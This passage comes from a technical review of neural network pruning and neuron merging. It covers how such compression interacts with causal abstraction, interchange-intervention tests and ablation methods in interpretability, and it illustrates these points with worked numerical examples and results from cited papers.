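The smallest case has two identical units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with an outgoing weight of 1, so $y = h_1 + h_2$. Merging them gives one unit $H$ with an outgoing weight of 2, so $y = 2H$. On an input that brings each unit to 3, both networks output 6.

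| Intervention | $y$ before merging | $y$ after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Raise one unit by 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Delete one unit | 3 | 0 |
| Raise both copies, or $H$, by 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete both copies, or $H$ | 0 | 0 |

The merged network computes the same function as the original and responds the same way to any intervention that gives both copies the same value. In the terms of causal abstraction, it is an exact abstraction of the original under those interventions, with $H$ standing for the pair. The same is true of Prabhakar's quotients. Interventions that give the copies different values have no counterpart in the merged network.

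Translating "raise one copy by 1" as "raise $H$ by a half" gives the right output in this example, but only because both copies contribute equally to the same sum. The translation fails for A and B, because raising A affects C and D by different amounts, and no change to the merged neuron can do that when C and D have also been merged into one neuron.

The merge also removes a safeguard. Suppose the network answers "yes" when $y$ is above 2. Deleting either copy leaves $y$ at 3 and the answer at "yes", whereas deleting $H$ changes the answer to "no". A deletion test would find each original unit dispensable and the merged one essential, though the function is the same in both networks. (This is plain duplication. It differs from self-repair, in which later components change their activity after a deletion.)

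Even without merging, the function doesn't determine how duplicate units share the work. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* points out that the output can depend only on the sum of two units' outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all produce the same function here, but deleting $h_1$ leaves $y$ at 3, 0 or −9 respectively. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a one-layer tanh network with any redundancy can be continuously changed into every other network of the same size and function, keeping that function all along the path. If half the units are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments is enough. Such a path can transfer a unit's entire job to a spare unit.

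Even someone who only observes activations can tell the merged network from the original. A common way to compare networks internally is to take the inner product of a layer's activation patterns for every pair of inputs. Two duplicate units add the same term to this inner product twice, while the merged unit adds it only once. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing these operations.

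Two-unit ReLU networks trained to output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1 reached two families of solutions with different functions. After redundant units were added, networks with exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated similarity patterns, while networks with different functions could have highly correlated ones. Under some conditions, choosing the smallest weights that realize a function makes the pattern unique. Unless something in training favours such weights, a similarity score between an original network and a merged one is weak evidence of whether they compute the same function.

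### Units that almost match

Exact redundancy is rare. Only a vanishing fraction of all possible weights meet any of the tanh conditions, although training doesn't produce weights at random and may well favour redundant ones. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) states that the exact equality needed for a lossless replacement "virtually never holds" in real networks. The practical question is therefore how close a network is to one with redundant units.

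*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) examines how few units would be enough if every weight and bias could move by up to some small amount $\varepsilon$. This is hard to answer. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, sorting the units by their incoming weights and biases brings matching units together. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, two units can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Take three units with equal biases, incoming weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Moving all three weights to 1.0 makes the units identical, so one unit is enough. But a fast method that takes the units in order starts a group at 0.9, adds 1.0, and then needs a second group for 1.1, which is too far from 0.9.

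Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of units is enough. No method can be both fast and right in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The fast method still gives an upper bound on the number needed, and good approximations may often be possible. But a search that finds little to merge may have missed units that could be merged.

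### How far small errors can grow

Prabhakar's approximate version of bisimulation lets the biases and summed weights within a group differ by up to $\delta$. The reduced network is then no longer unique, since it depends on which member's weights one keeps, and its outputs may differ from the original's by as much as

$$b\,\frac{(2a)^k - 1}{2a - 1}$$

(This includes Chau and colleagues' correction of what they take to be a misprint.) Here $k$ is the number of layers after the input. For ReLU networks, $a$ is the largest number of neurons in a layer times the largest weight, and $b$ is proportional to $\delta$ and at least $\delta$. With 100 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and four layers, $a$ is 10 and the fraction is 8,421. A tolerance of 0.001 then gives a bound of at least 8.4, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes.

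Chau and colleagues derive another bound that covers a whole set of inputs and is easier to calculate, but it can also grow exponentially with depth. The errors they measured were far smaller than the theoretical maximum. They were also the first to implement Prabhakar's method, which removed up to 55% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy in networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Replacing neurons with weighted combinations of others, which is related to the affine replacement in the next section, raised this figure to 80%.

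Comparing the original and compressed networks directly avoids the build-up of worst cases. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) join them into one large network whose output is the difference between the two networks' outputs, then calculate the range of that difference over a set of inputs. They use "bisimulation" in a much weaker sense than Prabhakar does, to refer only to the largest gap between outputs.

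### Passing on a pruned neuron's contribution

Kim and colleagues' method, which needs no data or retraining, applies the exact ReLU rule to neurons whose incoming weights are only roughly proportional. It first chooses which neurons to keep, using any ordinary criterion. For each removed neuron, it finds the kept neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. It then multiplies the removed neuron's outgoing weights by the ratio of the sizes of the two neurons' incoming weights and adds the result to the kept neuron's outgoing weights.

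Kim and colleagues compared pruning with merging on image classifiers. VGG-16, a convolutional network, classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Removing about 64% of its parameters lowered its accuracy to 88.7% with plain pruning and 93.2% with merging. On a smaller network that classified clothing, removing 80% of the neurons reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 66.8%, and merging raised it to 80.0%. The advantage may not last through retraining, since pruned and merged versions of another network, ResNet-56, reached similar accuracy after fine-tuning.

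Despite these scores, the removed neurons were not necessarily near-copies of the kept ones. In the convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues accepted a match whenever the cosine similarity was at least 0.1, which allows directions about 84 degrees apart, though many of the actual matches may have been much closer. They also measured how far activations in a late layer had moved from their original values. In VGG-16 the average change was 4.3 times the original activation after plain pruning and 1.5 times after merging. Units with tiny original activations can inflate such an average, but the merged network's internal states still changed noticeably, even though it gave nearly the same answers and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

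The scaling rule doesn't work for sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response runs from 0 to 1. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) replace each cluster of units with one new unit. They average the cluster's activations on each input, apply the inverse of the sigmoid to find the total input that would produce that average, and fit the new unit's incoming weights to those totals by least squares. The new unit's outgoing weights are the sums of the old units' outgoing weights.

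This let them test separately what information helps in choosing clusters and what helps in building the new units. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Accuracy after compression was highest when they clustered units by their weights and used activations on training images to build the replacements. Activations on random noise also worked fairly well for building replacements, but worked badly for clustering. Results on images of clothing were similar but less clear, and they haven't tried larger networks or other activation functions.

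Their clustering by weights included the outgoing weights, which activations don't reveal. A short calculation suggests why that helps. Suppose two units have activations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and outgoing weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a unit with the average activation and an outgoing weight of $w_1 + w_2$ replaces them. The error in the next layer's input is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(z_1 - z_2)$$

which is small if either the activations or the outgoing weights are similar. Units that respond quite differently can therefore merge harmlessly if the next layer uses only their sum. Such a merge may even preserve the outputs perfectly, but it discards any distinction between the units that someone might have wanted to study.

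### Units that agree only on the data

Two units can match in their weights or only in their activations on a sample of inputs. Chau and colleagues found that methods based on activations generally preserved accuracy better than those based on weights. Kuniya and Ohkubo found the opposite for their clusters, perhaps because of the outgoing weights. A match in activations holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Units with matching weights have equal activations for any values of the units that feed them, including values that somebody has inserted.

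Suppose two earlier ReLU units, $p$ and $q$, happen to be equal on every input in the data. They feed two later units:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + q), \quad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + 2q), \quad y = u + v$$

$u$ and $v$ are always equal on the data, so we could keep $u$ and double its outgoing weight. Kim and colleagues' rule would do the same if we chose to remove $v$, because the two sets of incoming weights have the same size and a cosine similarity of 0.8. We could also keep $v$ and double its outgoing weight, or build a new unit with the average incoming weights, 1.5 and 1.5, and an outgoing weight of 2. All three smaller networks produce exactly the same outputs as the original on the data.

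If we take a run in which $p$ and $q$ are both 1 and replace only $p$ with its value from a run in which both are 3, then in the original network $u$ becomes 7 and $v$ becomes 5, so $y$ is 12. The network that kept $u$ outputs 14, the one that kept $v$ outputs 10, and the one with the average unit outputs 12. Only the averaged network matches the original after this swap, and measuring accuracy on the data could not have identified it.

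## Replacing units and testing the smaller network by intervention

In the last example, three smaller networks gave identical outputs on the data, and only swapping internal values showed which one still responded like the original. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee builds a pruning method around such tests. The method uses a quick-to-compute estimate of the damage to pick units to remove, replaces them with something simpler, and measures how often the smaller network agrees with the original after interchange interventions.

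### Constants and affine rules

The method can replace a unit's activation $a_j$ with a constant. It can also use an affine function of a few retained units in the same layer, which is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant:

$$a_j := \beta + \sum_{k \in P} w_k a_k$$

The set $P$ usually consists of the retained units whose activations correlate most strongly with $a_j$.

Both replacements can be folded into the next layer's parameters. A constant goes into the biases, as the average of 1.1 did in the first example. For an affine rule, suppose the replaced unit has an outgoing weight of 2 and the rule is $0.5a_k + 1$. Its contribution to the next layer becomes $a_k + 2$, so we add 1 to the outgoing weight of unit $k$, add 2 to the bias and delete the replaced unit. This extends Kim and colleagues' neuron merging, which pairs each removed neuron with a single other neuron and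 uses no constant.

On every input, the smaller network outputs exactly what the original would output if the removed units were forced to follow their replacement rules. Any difference between the two networks' outputs therefore comes from the rules, not from the folding.

Replacing a unit with a constant is therefore a permanent ablation. Asiaee's tests use the fixed translation between units described earlier and exclude interventions on the removed units.

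### Estimating the damage

A layer of 512 units has more than $10^{150}$ subsets of 256, so nobody can run swaps on all of them. Asiaee instead approximates the change in the loss (the error that training minimizes) to second order, much as Optimal Brain Damage did for weights. For input $s$ in a calibration sample of $n$ inputs, let $a_s$ be the unit's activation, $g_s$ the slope of the loss as that activation changes, and $h_s$ its curvature. Replacing the unit with a constant $c$ then changes the average loss by about

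$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s g_s(c - a_s) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_s h_s(c - a_s)^2$$

If the total curvature is positive, the best constant is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

Suppose there are two inputs, with activations of 0 and 4, curvatures of 3 and 1, and slopes of zero. The mean activation is 2, but the best constant is 1, because the loss is more sensitive on the input where the activation is 0. The estimated cost is 3 at the best constant and 4 at the mean. A unit's score is its cost at the best constant, and the method removes the units with the lowest scores. (Optimal ablation, which comes up in the next section, also looks for a best constant, but uses the actual loss.)

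In a classifier, the last hidden layer usually feeds directly into the logits, the raw scores, one per class, that the network converts into probabilities. For a unit in that layer, the curvature $h_s$ equals the variance of its outgoing weights across the classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. With two classes and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the curvature is 1 when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, but only about 0.04 when it gives them 99% and 1%. A few inputs with uncertain predictions can therefore dominate a unit's score.

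The approximation should be most accurate for units that hardly vary, which is where the method relies on it most. Asiaee bounds the error by a term that grows with the cube of the distance between the constant and the actual activations, and that distance is small for these units.

Removing many units at once is riskier, because the method adds up their separate scores as if their effects didn't interact. Asiaee tested this assumption on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In random blocks of 32 units, the interaction terms had a norm 85% as large as that of the whole curvature matrix, so the assumption failed. Recalculating the scores halfway through helped somewhat. When Asiaee cut the last hidden layer from 256 units to 128 in two steps instead of one, IIA rose from 0.584 to 0.614. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models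 with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) also revises its pruning decisions to account for the cumulative effect of earlier removals.

### When the score becomes variance

If every slope is zero and every curvature has the same value $\alpha$, the best constant is the mean activation and the score is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\mathrm{Var}(a_j)$. Ranking units by this score is the same as ranking them by variance. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) applies this rule to the MLP layers of image models, removing the neurons whose activations vary least and moving their mean activations into the next layer's biases.

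Berisha and colleagues call variance the optimal criterion because it equals the expected squared error from replacing an activation with its mean. But this error is measured in the activation itself, before the next layer multiplies it by the unit's outgoing weights, which can make it much larger or negligible.

The latest version of Asiaee's paper requires the slope to be zero on each input. An earlier version assumed that the slopes only had to average to zero, but that isn't enough. Suppose the activations are again 0 and 4, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. Moving both activations to their mean of 2 raises the loss by about 1 on each input, ignoring curvature. A trained classifier doesn't quite meet the newer condition, because its loss usually still has some slope on any input where it isn't completely certain of the right answer.

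The choice of constant matters a great deal. Under the same two assumptions, setting a unit to zero raises the loss by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times its mean squared activation, which is the variance plus the square of the mean. The nearly constant third unit in the first example has a variance of 0.01 and a mean square of 1.22. Berisha and colleagues removed half the MLP neurons from DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies images. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 66.4% when they moved the means into the biases, and to 26.0% when they did not. Ten epochs of fine-tuning removed most of this difference, bringing the two versions to 81.0% and 80.6%.

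Asiaee derives the corresponding formulas for attention heads but does not rely on them in the main experiments. A head's mean output can differ at each position in the text, while an ordinary bias adds the same constant at every position.

### Variance times outgoing weights

A better score for the last hidden layer follows from a short calculation. The logits are $z = Wa + b$, and the column $W_{:,j}$ contains unit $j$'s outgoing weights. Replacing $a_j$ with its mean $\mu_j$ changes the logits by $W_{:,j}(\mu_j - a_j)$. The average squared size of that change is

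$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\|W_{:,j}\|^2$$

Asiaee removes the units for which this logit distortion is smallest. The score needs no labels because it compares the smaller network's logits with those of the original.

Suppose unit A has a variance of 1 and outgoing weights with a norm of 3, while unit B has a variance of 9 and outgoing weights with a norm of 0.5. The variance rule removes A because its variance is lower. The distortion scores are $1 \times 9 = 9$ for A and $9 \times 0.25 = 2.25$ for B, so the distortion rule removes B. Removing B distorts the logits a quarter as much as removing A would.

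If A is a ReLU unit, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. A's variance becomes 100 and its outgoing norm becomes 0.3, so its distortion score is still $100 \times 0.09 = 9$. But the variance rule now removes B instead of A. Asiaee proves that suitable rescalings can put the units of a layer in any order of variance, as long as every unit's activation varies. The variance rule's choice therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each unit's activations.

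In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) had already argued for pruning criteria that don't depend on scale. They multiply the weights along each path through the network. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 has a path product of 6, and so does its rescaled version with weights of 20 and 0.3. They prove that when weights are pruned, the total change in these products limits how far the outputs can move on any input of a given size. This bound needs no calibration data, but it describes the worst case, whereas the distortion score estimates the average error on a particular kind of input. The bound also doesn't cover attention layers.

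Before Asiaee's paper, An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the distortion formula in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*. They applied it to the layers of LLaMA language models, where it measures the error in the next layer's input instead of the logits. They tested it by pruning half of LLaMA-7B and measuring perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With their own method of dividing the cuts among layers, perplexity rose from 12.6 to 31.8 when they pruned by the distortion formula and to 33.3 when they pruned by variance alone. When they pruned every layer equally, variance alone did slightly better, at 55.4 against 57.6. The outgoing weights seem to help in most settings, but how the cuts were divided among layers mattered more.

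The distortion scores of several units sum to the exact error from removing them together only if the units' errors neither reinforce nor cancel each other. For example, if two units each have a variance of 1 and a single outgoing weight of 1, their scores sum to 2. But removing both produces an average squared error of 4 if they always rise and fall together, and zero if they always move in opposite directions.

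### From small errors to equal answers

A small average error in the logits doesn't by itself guarantee high IIA, because IIA measures how often the two networks give the same answer. Asiaee connects the two using the margin, which is the gap between the original network's two highest logits after a swap. If no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap between any two logits shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the networks give the same answer whenever the margin is larger than $2\varepsilon$.

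Let $D$ be the average squared logit error over the swaps, summed over classes. By Markov's inequality, some logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$ in at most a fraction $D/\varepsilon^2$ of the swaps. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \Pr(\text{margin} \le 2\varepsilon) - \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for any $\varepsilon$. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, then $\varepsilon$ can be taken up to $\gamma/2$, which gives the certificate

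$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

With $D = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$, this guarantees an IIA of at least 0.90. With $\gamma = 1$ the guarantee falls to 0.60, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is −0.60, which is uninformative because IIA cannot be negative. A single swap that leaves the original network's output nearly tied between two classes brings $\gamma$ close to zero and makes the certificate useless.

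The longer inequality is less strict. If $D$ is 0.1 and 5% of swaps have a margin of 2 or less, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 guarantees an IIA of at least 0.85. If 30% do, the guarantee drops to 0.60. Swaps that mix values from two different images probably produce many small margins. Asiaee reports no measured value for the certificate, so we don't know whether it gives a useful bound for the networks in the experiments.

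### Testing the rules on rescaled networks

To test the rescaling argument, Asiaee multiplied each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor, divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, and ran the selection again. The overlap between the old and new sets of retained units (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either) was 1.00 for the distortion score and about 0.35 for variance. Two random halves of a layer would have an overlap of about 0.33.

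The earlier version of the paper gives more detail for a network trained on handwritten digits, with 256 of 512 units kept. With factors between 0.01 and 100, variance-based selection had an overlap of 0.40 and its IIA dropped to 0.59, slightly above the 0.55 for random selection. The distortion score gave an IIA of 0.78. The swaps favor neither rule, because each network receives values from its own runs, which are already on the right scale.

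Without artificial rescaling, the two rules performed almost equally well on the same digit network, with an IIA of 0.782 for the distortion score and 0.776 for variance. Ordinary training doesn't multiply units by random factors of up to 100, so this result suggests that variance is a reasonable guide in networks trained the ordinary way. The rescaling test shows that the variance rule can fail badly, but it gives less evidence of how often it does.

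### Agreement under swaps

On the CIFAR-10 network, Asiaee compared selecting units by distortion score with selecting them at random, at three keep fractions. In both cases, Asiaee folded the removed units' means into the biases.

| Keep fraction | IIA with distortion score | IIA with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.858 | 0.723 |
| 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | 0.483 | 0.378 |

Choosing units by distortion works clearly better than choosing them at random. But the number of units kept matters at least as much, since keeping 75% at random gives a higher IIA than keeping 50% chosen by distortion. Even when units are chosen by distortion, the half-size network disagrees with the original on about a third of swaps.

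The full second-order score did worse than this simple special case. With half the CIFAR-10 units retained, the score based on slopes and curvatures reached an IIA of 0.584, only a little above random. A related score weighted by curvature also came last of the three rules on handwritten digits, at 0.732. This is probably because curvature nearly vanishes on inputs where the network is confident, so these scores reflect only a few uncertain inputs. Swaps create internal states unlike those that any of these inputs produce, and an estimate of average logit error may generalize better to those states.

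The numbers in different rows aren't strictly comparable. Only retained units can be included in a swap, and in the digit experiments each is included with probability one half. A swap therefore changes about 37% of the layer's original units at a keep fraction of 0.75, but only about 12% at 0.25. Two selection rules with the same keep fraction also retain different units, so they are tested with different swaps.

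A follow-up paper, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), points out that a fidelity score holds only for a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Swapping each unit with a probability of 0.1 tests fidelity under mild changes, and a probability of 0.5 tests it under severe ones. A network could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

The follow-up also provides error bars. With $n$ independently drawn swaps, the measured IIA is within

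$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For 2,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is about 0.03 either way. The formula assumes that the experimenter chose $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the result as it comes in, and stops when it looks good, needs a wider margin, and a simple version that allows for this gives about 0.07 after 2,000 swaps.

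Researchers may also want to test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, which would bias a plain average. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to the swaps that are drawn more often as a result. If at least half the draws still come from the original distribution, no swap gets more than twice its normal weight.

Comparing two pruned versions of the same network over several training runs is more precise than looking at each score separately. For the digit network, the difference of 0.006 between the distortion and variance rules had a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.012, so it may be zero. The distortion score did clearly better on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the smaller network's class probabilities are from the original's. The divergence after swaps was 0.578 with the distortion score and 0.609 with variance. The distortion score also did better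 when the calibration sample covered only five of the ten classes. With 2,000 calibration inputs, the divergence on images from all ten classes was 0.480, against 0.599 for variance.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can hide most of these differences. When Asiaee pruned the final block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, fine-tuning restored full accuracy even with random selection. This was a single run on one of several blocks, so it is mostly evidence that the rest of the network had plenty of capacity to compensate.

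Berisha and colleagues pruned the same model more heavily, removing half the MLP neurons across all its blocks. The choice of rule still mattered after fine-tuning, but much less than before.

| Selection rule | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 3.6% | 68.5% |
| SNIP (slope of the loss) | 24.9% | 69.1% |
| Smallest variance | 39.6% | 70.6% |

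The original model's accuracy was 72.0%. Accuracy under the best and worst pruning rules differed by 36 percentage points, but ten epochs of fine-tuning reduced the gap to about 2 points. Good accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a pruning rule found the units the original network relied on.

### Swaps next to the output

The most serious limit of these experiments is that, for the networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, Asiaee prunes and swaps units in the last hidden layer, after which only a linear map remains. In the digit experiments, the earlier layers don't have to run again, because the program stores their activations once and recomputes the logits for each swap. This takes less than 8 milliseconds for 2,000 swaps.

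With constant replacements, a swap at this point can't change the error that pruning introduced. Write $\tilde a_K$ for the retained units' activations after a swap, $a_S$ for the removed units' activations in the original network, and $c$ for the constants that replace them. The two networks' logits are

$$z_{\text{original}} = W_K\tilde a_K + W_S a_S + b$$
$$z_{\text{reduced}} = W_K\tilde a_K + W_S c + b$$

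The difference is $W_S(c - a_S)$ whatever values the swap inserts, and the swap changes only the margin. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the setup.

For example, suppose a network with two units returns "yes" when $y = a_1 + a_2 - 3$ is above zero, and we replace $a_2$ with its mean of 1. On an input where $a_1$ is 6 and $a_2$ is 1.5, $y$ is 4.5 in the original network and 4 in the reduced one, so both return "yes". If we then copy in $a_1 = 1.8$ from another input, $y$ becomes 0.3 in the original and −0.2 in the reduced network, so only the original returns "yes". The error is 0.5 in both cases, but it changes the result after the swap because the original's $y$ is now close to the threshold.

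This would explain how the digit network, with half its last hidden layer removed, could keep 98% accuracy while its IIA fell to 0.78. On ordinary images, the margins are large enough that the error doesn't change the answer, but they often aren't after half the retained units take values from another image. In that case, IIA indicates how much error there can be in unusual states before the answers change, but it doesn't test whether the smaller network follows the same steps as the original. The layers that carry out those steps weren't pruned, so they are identical in both networks.

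Asiaee's experiment with a logical formula has the same gap. The network learns to compute

$$\mathrm{XOR}(\mathrm{AND}(x_1, x_2), \mathrm{OR}(x_3, x_4))$$

which suggests an obvious series of steps, with the AND and the OR coming first. Keeping 32 of the last hidden layer's 64 units by distortion score preserved essentially perfect accuracy and gave an IIA of 0.93, against 0.79 for random selection. However, the swaps exchange individual retained units and not the values of the AND or the OR, so a high IIA doesn't show that either network computes them. A stronger test would prune an early layer and then swap activations several layers later, where the effects of pruning have had a chance to accumulate.

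### Why affine replacement does worse

On the CIFAR-10 network at a keep fraction of 0.50, affine replacement had an IIA of about 0.26, while random selection with constants had 0.538. Affine replacement did worse even though an affine rule can reproduce a constant by setting its weights to zero. The choice of retained units for the rule made almost no difference, as picking them at random gave 0.266 and picking the most correlated ones gave 0.264. The affine network was still about 87% accurate on ordinary images but failed under swaps.

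Asiaee attributes the weak results to extra capacity without a strong inductive bias, meaning that the rule can fit the data in more ways but has little to guide it towards the right one. The benefit also depends on the measure, because affine rules can improve the predicted class while distorting the class probabilities.

Another explanation, inferred from the method rather than given by Asiaee, is that affine replacement changes the effect of intervening on a retained unit. In the original network, two units in the same layer may be correlated because they respond to the same inputs, but neither influences the other. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating a simple model's variables inside a network, points out that swapping one coordinate of a layer leaves the others unchanged. Once we fold a removed unit into a retained one, the fitted rule turns their correlation into a causal link, so changing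 the retained unit also changes the removed unit's contribution.

In the two-unit example, suppose $a_2$ is always exactly a quarter of $a_1$. The affine rule $a_2 := 0.25a_1$ gives the smaller network $y = 1.25a_1 - 3$, which matches the original's output on every ordinary input. When a swap changes $a_1$ from 6 to 1.8, $a_2$ stays at 1.5 in the original, and $y$ is 0.3. The smaller network outputs −0.75, as if $a_2$ had fallen to 0.45.

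| | Original $y$ | $y$ with $a_2$ constant | $y$ with $a_2$ affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, $a_1 = 6$ | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| After the swap, $a_1 = 1.8$ | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.75 |

The affine rule has no error before the swap and about twice the constant's error after it. The merged duplicates in the previous section had the same problem, since raising one copy by 1 had twice the effect after the merge. A better fit to ordinary activations can't fix this, which may be why choosing more closely correlated units didn't help.

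Results on handwritten digits are more mixed. With only 64 of 512 units retained and 16 units in each rule, affine replacement raised accuracy by 6 percentage points and IIA by 5 compared with constants, but it also raised the KL divergence under swaps by 1.18. These results use the setup from the earlier version of the paper, whereas the CIFAR-10 results use a corrected procedure for fitting the rules. With so few units left, constants discard so much information that an affine rule may give higher IIA despite the false causal links. The large rise in divergence is consistent with those links distorting the logits.

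## What deleting a unit shows about its role

Deleting a unit by replacing it with a constant makes a network smaller. It is also the usual experiment for finding out what the unit did. The experimenter measures the resulting damage and infers the unit's role from it. What we can infer depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds.

### Four ways to delete a unit

Later layers take the unit's activation as input, so an experimenter who deletes the unit has to choose a value to replace it. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least on the task being studied. They find this constant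 by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

None of these values depends on the current input, so every method removes all the information the activation carried about that input. If one method does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the value it inserts. Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion and the harm from the inserted value spoofing. The inserted value can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one. It can also conflict with the other activations, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

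Suppose a unit's activation $a$ is 1, 5 or 6, equally often, and the next layer computes its distance from 3:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - a)$$

The output is then 2, 2 or 3. If the network answers "yes" whenever $y$ is above 1.5, it always answers "yes".

| Ablation | Value inserted | $y$ afterwards | Mean squared change in $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | yes |
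| Mean | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | no |
| Resample | 1, 5 or 6 | 2, 2 or 3 | 0.44 | yes |
| Optimal | 5.33 | 2.33 | 0.22 | yes |

The unit looks indispensable under mean ablation and dispensable under the other three methods. Its mean is 4, a value it never takes, and inserting that value produces a lower output than any real input does. Missing information accounts for at most 0.22 of the damage from mean ablation, and at least 1.78 comes from inserting the 4.

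Real models show a similar gap. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the loss that the older methods measured came from the inserted value.

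They also compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little else. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to this method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

However, the best constant depends on the inputs. On a test set of only dog photographs, optimal ablation of a unit that separates dogs from cats has almost no effect, because the constant can be the unit's usual value for dogs. Li and Janson also warn that their constants may activate a mechanism the model did not use before. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms, since redundancy wastes capacity.

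### From little damage to no role

Suppose deleting a unit barely changes the output. The conclusion that the unit does nothing needs several further assumptions:

- The deletion changed the unit's value. If a unit has the same activation on 99% of inputs, resampling usually puts back the value it already had.
- The test included the inputs on which the unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky's exception unit was needed for only one input pattern in 16.
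- The measure could detect the change. Accuracy misses any shift in the logits that leaves the top answer in place.
- No other unit was doing the same job or could take it over.
- The unit's effects did not cancel out.
- A unit with no effect on the output has no role in the computation.

An experimenter can check the inserted value, the inputs and the measure. Redundancy and cancellation are harder to detect, because deleting one unit at a time may never reveal them.

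Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a reason to doubt the last assumption on the list. A unit can influence a second unit that influences the output, without the output depending on the first unit. In an analogous case, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

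Mueller's example from a real network is a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which earlier researchers had found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it, because the search had kept only components with a large enough effect on the output. Mueller instead searched for components that affected that feature, and found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. Leaving these features out might not matter to someone who only wants to prune the model, but they are needed to explain how it recognizes a sequence.

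### OR gates, AND gates and cancellation

Let $A$ and $B$ be two units that both have the value 1 on some input. The table gives the output of four small networks on that input after zero ablation.

| Network | Intact | $A$ deleted | $B$ deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A - B$, with $B$ computed separately | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
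| $A - B$, with $B$ a copy of $A$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR gate, either unit is enough, so each looks useless when deleted alone. Mueller argues that any method that relies on what would have happened without a component will systematically miss causes of this kind. A pruning method that tests units in turn will delete whichever it tests first and then keep the other as essential, even though the two were equally important.

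Deleting one unit at a time does identify both units of the AND gate, but counts the same effect twice. Each unit appears responsible for the whole output of 1, so their effects add up to 2.

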